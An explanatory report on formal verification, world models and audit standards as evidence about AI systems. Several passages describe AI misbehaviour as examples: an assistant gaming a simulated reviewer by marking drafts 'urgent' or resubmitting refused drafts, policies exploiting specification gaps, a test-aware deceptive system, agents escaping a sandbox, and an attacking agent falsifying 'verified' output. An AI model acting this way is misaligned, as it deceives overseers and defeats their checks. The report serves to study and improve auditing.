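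A test of average accuracy would miss this. Suppose, for illustration, that the corridor is safe on 95% of trips, both in reality and in the model. The shortcut is safe on 70% of trips, but the model predicts 99%, an error of 29 percentage points. If only 2% of the recorded trips used the shortcut, the average error over the record is about 0.6 points. After training, the robot always takes the shortcut, so the average error rises to 29 points even though the model has not changed.

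The same can happen in the office if a language model plays the reviewer during training. If the simulated reviewer approves any draft marked "urgent", the assistant will learn to mark all its drafts "urgent". Engineers therefore have to collect the data for the monitoring bound with the final policy, because steps recorded under an earlier policy may come from parts of the environment that the final policy hardly visits. After any retraining, they have to start the count again.

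Delgrange suggests that the verifier should mark routes with too little data as uncertified and steer exploration towards them. Another option is safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of all models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model in the set. The set would include a model with forklifts in the shortcut, so the robot would stay in the corridor. But according to Delgrange, existing methods need a lot of data and do not scale beyond small problems.

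### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of reasoning to advanced AI through an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. Every system would come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a safety specification, a verifier and a world model (their term for the environment model). The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The world model should cover all future effects that bear on safety and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

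They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. Testers may miss serious failures, and a deceptive system could recognise the test and behave differently. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

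The proposal allows world models that offer very different levels of assurance. A black-box simulator trained on data offers little. Causal models that human experts have fully checked offer more, and models formally derived from the laws of physics offer still more. The strongest guarantee holds in every possible world, so it needs no world model. A designer can combine levels, for instance by modelling the sensors rigorously and the people loosely.

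The main objection is that open-ended environments are too complex to model well enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. It gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software, which did not guarantee anything about the landing itself. The essay cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

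The essay also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulation, nobody could measure a body's starting state in enough detail.

In a reply published with the essay, a reader argues that the actual proposals are narrower. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Such a machine has to recognise particular sequences but does not need a model of the human body. This answers much of the essay's objection but also weakens the proof's guarantee, because the machine would still synthesise a dangerous sequence that is not on its list.

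Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection, pointing out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. But the guarantee weakens quickly over long runs. With an error of 0.001 per step, a proof covering 200 steps guarantees only an 82% chance of meeting the specification in reality. The developer also has to justify the error figure, which is particularly hard in an open environment.

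They further argue that an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough, in which case good world models should be possible too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this with a theorem that one can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent, but it leaves scalable extraction methods to future work. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the agent might choose, whereas the agent needs to predict only the results of the plan it does choose.

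Their broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, considers this insufficient. A developer with a proof still has to convince others that the world model matches reality, and the speaker would prefer developers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Explicit assumptions are useful when somebody can monitor them, as with the approval field. It is much less clear what a monitor would measure to check an assumption about how readers will react to a chatbot's answers.

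Researchers have recently tried to learn world models that people or verifiers can check. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) represents an environment as a readable program instead of neural network weights. Engineers can then check whether the model is coherent, and a policy's score in that program does not contain the errors of a learned simulator. The program can still differ from the real environment. Delgrange's research agenda outlines a system in which a language model writes such programs from observations, a model checker examines them, and the agent corrects them as it collects more data. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has already explored every state.

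*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that the gap between simulation and reality can never close completely. It still calls for combining learned models with control theory or formal verification because, without these, the models' predictions are unconstrained extrapolations.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that goes further in practice, though in a simple setting. An agent explores puzzle environments, infers their rules and states them in Lean, the proof assistant that AlphaProof uses. It can then prove that a goal is reachable or impossible, even for sequences of actions it has never tried. The proofs depend on the learned rules, which the agent tests by further interaction. If a prediction fails, the researchers can trace the failure to a specific rule, because Lean has already checked the reasoning.

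So far the method works in environments with discrete actions and immediate, visible results. It does not yet handle richer hidden states, delayed feedback or randomness, and the office assistant's work involves all three. The assistant cannot see whether the reviewer is on holiday, replies may arrive hours later, and the same request may get a different answer on another day.

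## What audit standards and laws require of formal evidence

An auditor who receives a proof about the office assistant, along with months of monitoring data, must decide whether they justify a finding. Financial auditors make the same kind of decision about invoices and bank confirmations, using the written test in ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Countries adopt it with small changes. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issued its current version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence*, in February 2026. It applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

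ISA 500 covers only audits of financial statements, so it does not bind auditors of AI systems. But its test for evidence is general enough to apply to a proof.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Auditors must obtain evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Appropriate evidence is relevant and reliable. According to XRB, auditors need more evidence when the risk of a misstatement is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

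Unlike a sample, a proof covers every permitted input, so a second proof of the same formula adds little beyond some protection against a faulty prover. Similarly, ten thousand programs that Dafny has accepted against the weak specification of `Find` are hardly better than one as evidence that the model writes correct searches. It matters more whether the auditor has evidence for every claim the finding depends on, including claims about the environment model and the labels.

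Relevance is the logical connection between the evidence and the claim under examination. It can depend on where the auditor starts. To find out whether a company overstates its debts, an auditor can examine the debts in its books. To find out whether it understates them, the auditor starts from later payments or unpaid invoices, because the missing debts aren't in the books. In the office, an auditor who checks each message in the assistant's log for approval can find only the unapproved messages that were logged. To find any others, the auditor has to start from the mail server's records.

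Evidence for one claim can't replace evidence for another. Counting a company's inventory shows that the goods exist but not what they are worth. Likewise, a proof about one program is not evidence about the model that wrote it.

The reliability of evidence depends on where it comes from and how it was prepared. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly. Proofs are reliable by this standard because the auditor can rerun the verifier on the same files. XRB calls this reperformance, the auditor's independent execution of a procedure that the company originally carried out. Silva and colleagues generate strength certificates designed for such rechecking.

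Rerunning the verifier doesn't make its inputs more reliable. The company usually wrote the specification, the environment model and the labelling function, and it also kept the training record. The auditor must evaluate whether information produced by the company is reliable enough, which can require evidence that it is accurate and complete. If the company trains five policies and hands over only the record of the best one, every number in that record may be accurate, but the record is incomplete. The auditor may also have to ask the company early to keep its data, since electronic records can disappear before the audit begins.

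If a company hires a specialist to write the specification, the auditor has to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it is appropriate evidence for the claim. If other evidence contradicts the proof, for example because a customer received a message that the reviewer had refused, the auditor must work out how to resolve the conflict. A company's refusal to provide information can also count as evidence.

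ISA 500 sets no numerical threshold for audit evidence. The auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, and uses professional judgement to decide what level that is. An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on departures from the environment model therefore does not by itself establish whether the risk is acceptably low.

### The draft revision of ISA 500

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, is revising ISA 500. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* gives 5 August to 15 December 2026 as the consultation period, so the new text is still a draft. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final version. The new rules would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, around mid-2029.

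AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standard-setter, describes three changes that would matter for formal evidence. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, while the current text only requires them to consider these. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The draft also lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter in a given case.

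Under this approach, a log of training rewards would at first count only as information. It could be accurate, complete and authentic, since the verifier did accept those outputs, and still be biased. Training raises this score whether or not the behaviour improves, as in the digit task that Moya and colleagues used. An optimised score causes the same problem for an auditor as the biased people or data sources that the drafters presumably had in mind.

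The draft of a companion standard, ISA 330, would also forbid auditors from favouring procedures likely to confirm what they have been told. Rerunning a verifier mostly confirms what the auditor was told. An auditor can look for contradictory evidence by searching for an incorrect program that the specification accepts.

### What aviation regulators accept as proof

Aviation has much more specific rules. Software for commercial aircraft has to meet the objectives in DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. In December 2011, the two bodies added DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, which allows proofs to replace some of the tests that DO-178C otherwise requires.

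DO-178C describes development as a series of steps. Engineers turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level software requirements, such as "the program is never in error state E1". They refine these into low-level requirements, such as which outputs a function must compute from which inputs. They then write the source code and compile it into the executable program. At each step, they must show that the result complies with what came before.

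*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. It also reports that nobody had attributed a fatality to a faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. That record excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement.

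A proof can be used only if the method that produced it is sound. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, described the supplement while it was still a proposal. It defines soundness in the usual way, as never certifying a false claim, and also requires a formal model, meaning one whose notation has a mathematically defined meaning. Theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation can all qualify. Abstract interpretation computes a safe approximation of everything a program can do, for example the range of values a variable might take. A language model that reads a program and labels it correct would not qualify, however often the label is right.

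A sound method can still have a faulty implementation, so a further document, DO-330, gives guidance on qualifying a tool, which means producing evidence that people can rely on its output. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* describe a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. In a parallel study, NASA contractors did the same for the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk. The simulations date from 2014 to 2016, and NASA commissioned them partly because formal tools had rarely been qualified.

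Engineers must also review how they translated each informal requirement into a formula. Brown and colleagues require the formula to be conservative, meaning that whatever satisfies the formula also satisfies the requirement. The strong "until" version of the office rule is conservative because it is stricter than the rule. The specification of `Find` without its third postcondition is not conservative, because a program can satisfy it and still violate the requirement.

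Moy and Ledinot write that engineers should also know, understand and justify all of a proof's assumptions, and give the range of values from a sensor as a typical example. If a proof assumes that a speed reading lies between 0 and 500, someone has to show that the sensor can't deliver 501 or that the software handles it.

### When a proof replaces tests

Engineers who test software under DO-178C must also show that they have tested enough. They check that every requirement has tests, then measure which parts of the code the tests executed. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

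This measurement makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't execute the code. A proof also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. DO-333 therefore replaces the measurement with four other activities, which Moy and Ledinot describe as follows:

| Activity | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Cover | The proof fully establishes each requirement, and its assumptions are justified |
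| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output |
| Dataflow | No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on |
| Extraneous | The program contains no code without a corresponding requirement |

A tool can do part of the completeness check, and a manual review has to do the rest. Suppose the specification of a program that releases the assistant's messages has one case for an approval and another for a refusal. A tool can detect that no case covers a time-out, but not that the specification should also mention the recipient. Moy and Ledinot state that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Under the proposal Brown and colleagues described, developers who couldn't demonstrate completeness had to go back to measuring which code their tests executed.

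The dataflow check would catch the problem with the office's approval field, because it would show that the approval can depend on the assistant's own output. The engineers would then have to remove the dependency or add a requirement that covers it.

DO-333 calls for a search for extraneous code by means other than formal analysis. No algorithm can find all unreachable code without also raising false alarms. A practical tool would have to miss some unreachable code, which would make the tool unsound for this purpose, and DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools.

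Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program, so developers must show that compilation preserves the properties they have proved. Brown and colleagues add that the executable program must always be tested, and that testing remains the main way of verifying it. For the office assistant, the corresponding step would be to show that a proof about one combination of prompt template, model and parser still holds for the combination the office installs.

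### Experience at Airbus, Dassault and NASA

Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft. In the process Moy and Ledinot describe, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as preconditions, postconditions and permitted dataflows, and another step produces the C code. A proof tool then checks every function. Engineers also analyse the compiled code and separately review the source code for unreachable parts. High-level requirements stay informal, so Airbus still tests how the parts work together.

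Dassault-Aviation experimented with proofs that abnormal inputs can't break its flight control software. The software comes in units of roughly 50,000 lines and has a few hundred properties to prove. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers dealt with the rest. Engineers previously justified these properties by hand because tests were too costly and inconclusive, so Dassault couldn't compare the costs of proof and testing. Airbus reports that its proofs take less effort overall than unit tests, mainly because engineers can easily repeat them after a change. But these reports come from the companies themselves and from AdaCore, which sells verification tools.

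NASA published Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* to help developers and certification authorities. Its worked examples apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system. They show what evidence each method produces and which DO-178C verification objectives it could satisfy. The examples don't amount to a complete certification effort, and NASA expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 provides.

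An AI auditor could copy the structure of these examples and ask for a list of claims, each with the method that supports it and the assumptions that somebody still has to check.

### Machine-learned components in aircraft

Under DO-178C, developers derive code from requirements. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from data, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing separate objectives for such components, called learning assurance. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. The report appeared in April 2023.

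The project addressed objectives for the stability of trained models and of learning algorithms, according to EASA. A trained model is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. For a network $f$ with one output, a typical property is

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the operating range. A learning algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data doesn't lead to a very different model.

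The project's use case was a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life. Suppose engineers prove that a one-degree change in a temperature reading never changes the estimate by more than ten hours. A network that outputs "500 hours" for every component would satisfy this property. A stability proof is therefore relevant to claims about robustness but not accuracy.

Cofer (2023), in Collins slides on the ForMuLA project, describes formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of key objectives and says that EASA validated this. Collins also presents the result as establishing its technical leadership. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, a report from the later MLEAP project, likewise says that ForMuLA identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. Neither description means that a regulator has approved a particular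 network on the basis of a proof.

MLEAP examined questions that a stability proof does not settle. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the final report, lists whether the data represent the conditions of use, whether the model generalises beyond those data, and how robust it is. The use cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance. The findings feed into EASA's rulemaking on AI but are not yet rules.

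In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues take a different approach. They base their safety argument on Overarching Properties and apply it to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Both agencies are thus looking for ways to supplement DO-333 when assuring machine-learned components.

### What AI laws and proposals require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not mention formal verification. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must document how they tested the system, including the metrics they used and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider could add a proof to this documentation, but the Act gives it no special status.

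Once the high-risk rules apply, many providers will be able to assess their own conformity. Some biometric systems and some regulated products must instead be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. The body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. Under the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, it can demand further evidence or tests, and it can test the system itself if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory.

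The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act doesn't require these providers to hire an outside auditor, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

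The Act requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to explain what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer who trains with a verifier would presumably describe the reward there. A regulator could learn from this description what the developer was aiming for, but it isn't evidence that the training achieved it.

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, but a duty to have an audit doesn't by itself determine which evidence an auditor may accept. Two California bills are mainly about who may audit or certify AI. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models.

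In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI developers. The levels range from audits over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The auditors would be third parties with access to non-public information. The levels would help readers of an audit report see how thorough the audit was, but an auditor who receives a proof would still have to judge its specification and assumptions.

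No standard for accepting a training reward as audit evidence has come to light in any of these laws, bills or proposals.

### Would the aviation rules work for AI?

The aviation rules are worth adopting mainly because they address weaknesses that have occurred in verified software. The requirement to justify assumptions addresses the kind of fault that Fonseca and colleagues found where verified code meets unverified code. The completeness check addresses weak specifications like those in VeriEquivBench, and the dataflow check would expose an approval field that the assistant can write to. DO-333 also assigns people the work that proofs can't do, such as reviewing whether a formula matches the original requirement.

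The rules also don't require developers to prove everything. Formal methods have to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach (Joyce, 2011, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*), so a developer can use a proof for a single requirement and tests for the others.

This comparison is harder to make for AI. Aviation regulators could ask whether a proof provided as much confidence as a detailed testing regime with a good record. AI developers have no conventional approach with a comparable record, so a proof could be at least as good as current practice and still not be good enough.

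Several of the activities in DO-333 also have no clear equivalent for a learned system. Engineers can trace a C function to a requirement, but not an individual weight in a neural network, so they can't identify extraneous behaviour by looking for parts of the network without a requirement. A complete set of requirements would have to specify the right output for every input condition, which is possible for a valve controller but not for an assistant that answers any e-mail a customer might write. Even a small change, such as a new prompt template, creates a new system to verify.

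Large networks may become easier to verify as tools improve, but completeness would remain a problem because somebody would still need to decide what counts as an acceptable answer to each e-mail.

These objections apply mainly to the learned policy and much less to the ordinary software around it. The office could put a small program between the assistant and the mail server that releases a message only if it has a valid approval for that exact text and recipient. Engineers could write complete requirements for this program, prove that the code meets them, check its dataflows and test the compiled version, much as Airbus does. An auditor could then accept the proof as evidence that unapproved messages don't get past the program, provided the assistant has no other way to send them. The proof would not be evidence that the drafts are accurate or polite, or that the reviewer reads them before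 approving.

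## Deciding whether a verifier-derived score counts as audit evidence

Suppose the office installs the small gate program between its assistant and the mail server, then gives an auditor the proofs about the gate, a monitoring log and the assistant's training rewards. The auditor first writes down the exact claim, because later checks cannot make up for a proof of the wrong statement. The auditor then establishes whether each piece of evidence concerns an artefact, a run or the policy, and replaces graded scores with verdicts. Next, the auditor rechecks the proofs with an independent tool and confirms that the verified version is the deployed one. Finally, the auditor tests the specifications and the environment model for omissions, and reports what remains unsupported.

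### Writing down the claim

A usable claim might read: "Version 3.2 of the gate forwards a message only if the review system holds an approval for the same text and recipient, assuming that only the review system can write approvals." An auditor can check the version, the requirement and the assumption separately.

A vague claim about a verified program can overstate what was proved. For example, ten AI agents wrote a compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than one gigabyte returns the original. For kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent fuzzed the library, running it 105 million times on automatically altered inputs, and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte archive with a declared size of several exabytes crashed the program, because nobody had specified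 the part that reads archive headers. The theorem covers only files written by the library's own compressor, so it does not show that the library handles every archive safely.

The formal statement can also be wrong. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that translated a long mathematical proof into Lean. The paper explains that Lean accepts a theorem that assumes its own conclusion as a hypothesis, so the project searched its theorems for hypotheses that resemble the conclusion. It also listed the axioms behind each theorem, after somebody discovered in April 2026 that one proof was missing. An auditor can check the gate's preconditions the same way, since a precondition that every message has a valid approval would make the proof worthless.

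### From scores to verdicts

Each piece of evidence supports only claims about the thing it describes:

| Evidence | What it concerns | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the gate | An artefact | A claim about every input the environment model allows |
| Monitoring log | Recorded runs | A claim about those runs, or a bound for similar ones |
| Pass rate on test tasks | The policy | An estimate for similar tasks |
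| Average training reward | Earlier versions of the policy | Nothing about the deployed policy by itself |

Very different results can also produce the same average graded score. An average of 0.94 over 100 attempts at a verified program could come from 94 accepted programs and six that scored 0, or from 100 programs that each scored 0.94 and all failed to verify. The auditor therefore asks for the verdict on every attempt. Retries also affect the result, since a model that passes 37% of independent attempts will pass at least once in ten attempts about 99% of the time.

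Even a list of verdicts is weaker evidence about a policy than a proof is about an artefact. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove that when a statistical model proposes candidates and a verifier checks them, each acceptance is correct no matter how the model found the candidate. A proof about the gate is therefore just as valid if a model needed ten thousand attempts to write it.

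Failing to find a way around the gate gives no such assurance. Kang and Kim prove that when a question is undecidable in general, a search with a fixed budget misses an existing answer in infinitely many cases, however good the model is. They apply this result to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which its agents ran, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

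If a verifier accepts a model's programs on 460 of 500 test tasks, the 92% pass rate is only an estimate of the rate on other tasks, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the model will be given, and that developers did not use them to train the model or choose among its versions.

### Rechecking the proof

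To recheck a proof, the auditor has to know which tools are in its trusted base. Verus, for example, turns a program and its specification into queries for z3, an SMT solver, which determines whether a formula about numbers, lists and similar data has a solution. Roughly, a solution to one of these queries would be a permitted input that breaks the specification, so Verus accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning no solution exists, for every query. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that this result is hard to check. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can test it against the formula, but an "unsatisfiable" result gives a reader nothing to inspect.

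Solvers sometimes report that a problem has no solution when it has one. Philipp used z3 to look for a set $B$ of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and for which $B \cup B$ has four members. It reported that no such set exists, although $\{0,1,2,3\}$ qualifies. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in z3 and another solver, cvc5, four of them soundness bugs. Three of the z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. According to TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, another cvc5 bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

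Some solver bugs waste time without giving an audit false assurance. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) includes an example in which z3 reports a solution where none exists. A verifier that relied on this answer would reject a correct program.

A solver can write down its reasoning as a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. Take four conditions on two true-or-false values:

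$$(1)\; x \vee y \qquad (2)\; x \vee \neg y \qquad (3)\; \neg x \vee y \qquad (4)\; \neg x \vee \neg y$$

The certificate first derives $x$ from conditions 1 and 2, because if $x$ were false, condition 1 would make $y$ true and condition 2 would fail. With $x$ true, condition 3 makes $y$ true and condition 4 fails, so no solution exists. The checker established this by following the listed steps, without doing its own search.

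Philipp had AI agents write such checkers and prove them correct. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Verus packages in about the time Verus itself took. All the packages came from Philipp's own work, so the success rate on other people's code could be lower.

Certificate checkers also have faults. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used checker, reads −010 as −8 because it interprets the leading zero as octal notation. It therefore accepted a proof that $x_8$ and $\neg x_{10}$ contradict each other. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in a checker for proofs about small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. In one evaluation, this checker left 7.2% of proof steps unchecked. A verified replacement rejected the forged certificates that the original had accepted.

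If a bug lets Lean's kernel accept a proof of "false", one can prove any statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that independent programs can guard against this by rechecking finished proofs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three faults that allowed a proof of "false", which a researcher at OpenAI reported using internal AI models. An independent checker, nanoda, caught the exploits of one fault but accepted a false proof based on another. The third fault was in Lean's memory management and did not affect checkers that run without it.

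A second checker protects only against faults it doesn't share with the first, and a proof can still get past both by exploiting a different bug in each. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a single proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in the checker nanoda.

The three faults fixed in Lean 4.34.0 can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. A policy trained to satisfy a verifier is an untrusted source. Language models can already help people find such faults. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits one such discovery to a person working with GPT-5.6 Sol.

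Rechecking the solver's answers does not help if the verifier generated the wrong query. Philipp lists three bugs in the part of Verus that translates source code, each of which lets a program verify with a false postcondition. In these cases z3's answer to the query is correct, so the certificate is valid. Another solver, Sundance, failed to process a command to withdraw an assumption and produced a valid proof of a different problem from the one in its input. To catch the Sundance error, a checker has to read the original input itself.

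The displayed result can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking an absurd proof as correct because of a fault in a string function outside the kernel. In Philipp's experiments, an attacking agent changed the code that prints the result so that a rejected proof could appear as "verified".

The trusted base also includes the compiler and the software that runs the program. Maltsis and Winterer reported 10 bugs in the C compiler GCC, five in Clang and three in the Rust compiler. Their published GCC and Rust examples are crashes, which developers notice. A compiler that silently produces a wrong program would be more dangerous. The fuzzing of the compression library found a silent fault in Lean's runtime. When a program requested a buffer of $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own data and the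 sum wrapped around to 23. The program then wrote into a buffer far too small.

| Part of the trusted base | Example of a fault | A recheck that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Misses a solution | A verified checker of the solver's certificate |
| Certificate checker | Misreads a number | A second checker with separate code |
| Verifier's translation | Asks the solver the wrong question | A different verifier that starts from the source code |
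| Compiler and runtime | Allocates too little memory | Tests of the compiled program |
| Specification | Omits a requirement | None of these |

The auditor can ask the company for what Philipp calls a trust manifest, a list of every unproved assumption and unchecked tool behind a result. A failed recheck leaves the claim unsupported until somebody explains the failure, but it does not by itself show that the program is wrong. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, notes that renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a verifier of this type fail on a proof it accepted before.

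### Matching the verified version to the deployed one

A proof about version 3.2 of the gate gives no assurance about version 3.3. The auditor can rebuild the program from the verified source and compare its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, with that of the program in use. The office must also show that the assistant cannot bypass the gate and that the gate reads approvals from the database named in the proof's assumptions.

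A proof assistant can accept a false statement if it runs code compiled from an outdated definition. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses compiled programs to speed up a large proof in Lean. Lean finds these programs by name and does not check that they match the definitions in the proof. The researchers compiled a toy program from an older version of its definition and used it to get Lean to accept a proof of "false". They also produced a second version of the main proof in which Lean's kernel evaluates every check, which is 100 to 1,000 times slower than running the compiled programs.

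One remedy is to freeze the files after certification. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) left two known documentation errors uncorrected because its records applied only to those exact files. The project had also found that one of its log-filtering scripts reported a failure as a success. Philipp automated the match between records and files for updates, so the system rejects any update without a validation report for that exact version.

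A verified design sometimes goes through several translations before it becomes the deployed product. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) follows a hardware design from its specification to the list of connected circuit elements. Lean's kernel checks the first translation, and solver-based comparisons check two later ones. The comparisons depend on a larger trusted base than the kernel check does, which the project discloses. An auditor should record which method supports each translation, because a strong proof for one does not strengthen the evidence for the others.

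Matching takes a lot of work when software changes often. According to Donaldson, reverifying the seL4 operating-system kernel after adding a single feature took its team about a person-year. A small gate is much easier to keep up to date than the assistant behind it.

### Looking for what training may have exploited

A sound proof stays valid however hard anyone trained the system to obtain it. But training can make failures more likely wherever the specification or the environment model leaves something out. Suppose that 1 in 100 policies that satisfy a specification does so by exploiting an omission. A policy chosen at random from those that pass would then do so with probability 1%. Now suppose that training compares 100 such policies and keeps the one with the highest reward, and that exploiting the omission earns slightly more, for example because it saves time. The chosen policy exploits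 the omission unless none of the 100 does, so the risk rises to

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The proof is equally valid in both cases. Policy-gradient training also makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, although it does not compare 100 finished policies.

To check the gate, the auditor can search for wrong programs that satisfy the gate's specifications and count departures from its environment model. To check claims about the assistant's own behaviour, the auditor also needs a requirement that developers never used as a reward. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot reveal errors the verifier accepted, and such a requirement adds information that the record lacks.

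Suppose developers reward the assistant for getting approval before it sends a message and for getting messages out. An assistant that resubmits a refused draft until the reviewer gives in satisfies both requirements. The office also forbids resubmitting unchanged drafts, but the developers kept that rule out of the reward. The auditor tests the assistant on 500 new tasks and finds that it follows the rewarded rules in 99% of them and the withheld rule in only 71%. That result would be strong evidence of a problem that the reward didn't measure.

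If the withheld rule follows logically from the rewarded rules, passing it provides no further evidence. The rule also loses value as evidence if developers use its results to choose among versions of the assistant, since they are then optimising for it.

Philipp's work shows how quickly a known test loses value. He planted a fixed list of defects to test the software that enforces his project's rules, found six gaps and closed them. After that, none of the listed defects got through. But an outside reviewer had earlier found two new variants that got past the first repair to the code that prints results. Philipp concludes only that the repairs stop the listed attacks.

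Developers may object to withholding a rule because training on every available rule should produce a better assistant. They are right about serious hazards, and nobody should leave a known danger in place to protect a measurement. A withheld rule is still useful, because the gate can use it to block resubmitted drafts. If engineers can prove that the deployed system satisfies a rule, they don't need to withhold it, because training does not weaken the proof.

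Withholding a rule from the rewards is useful only for claims that rest on samples of the policy's behaviour. It lets the auditor estimate how the policy behaves where training did not reward it, though that estimate may not apply to other kinds of hazard. After the audit, developers can add the rule to the rewards and write another for the next version. Withholding therefore delays training on one rule and requires developers to replace it.

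### Declining to endorse a claim

When evidence is missing, the auditor should withhold support even if the evidence on file looks good. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) presents a tool that does this for experiments with AI agents. The tool recomputes each claim from the records and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive".

The tool separates two questions. One is whether the records are sufficient to determine the claim. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be any two possible runs, $\phi_E$ the records kept from a run, and $c$ the true value of the claim. The records are sufficient if

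$$\phi_E(\tau_1) = \phi_E(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2).$$

If two runs leave the same records but the claim is true of only one, no calculation on those records can determine which. The score's value as audit evidence also depends on whether the records include every run that the experimenters committed to in advance.

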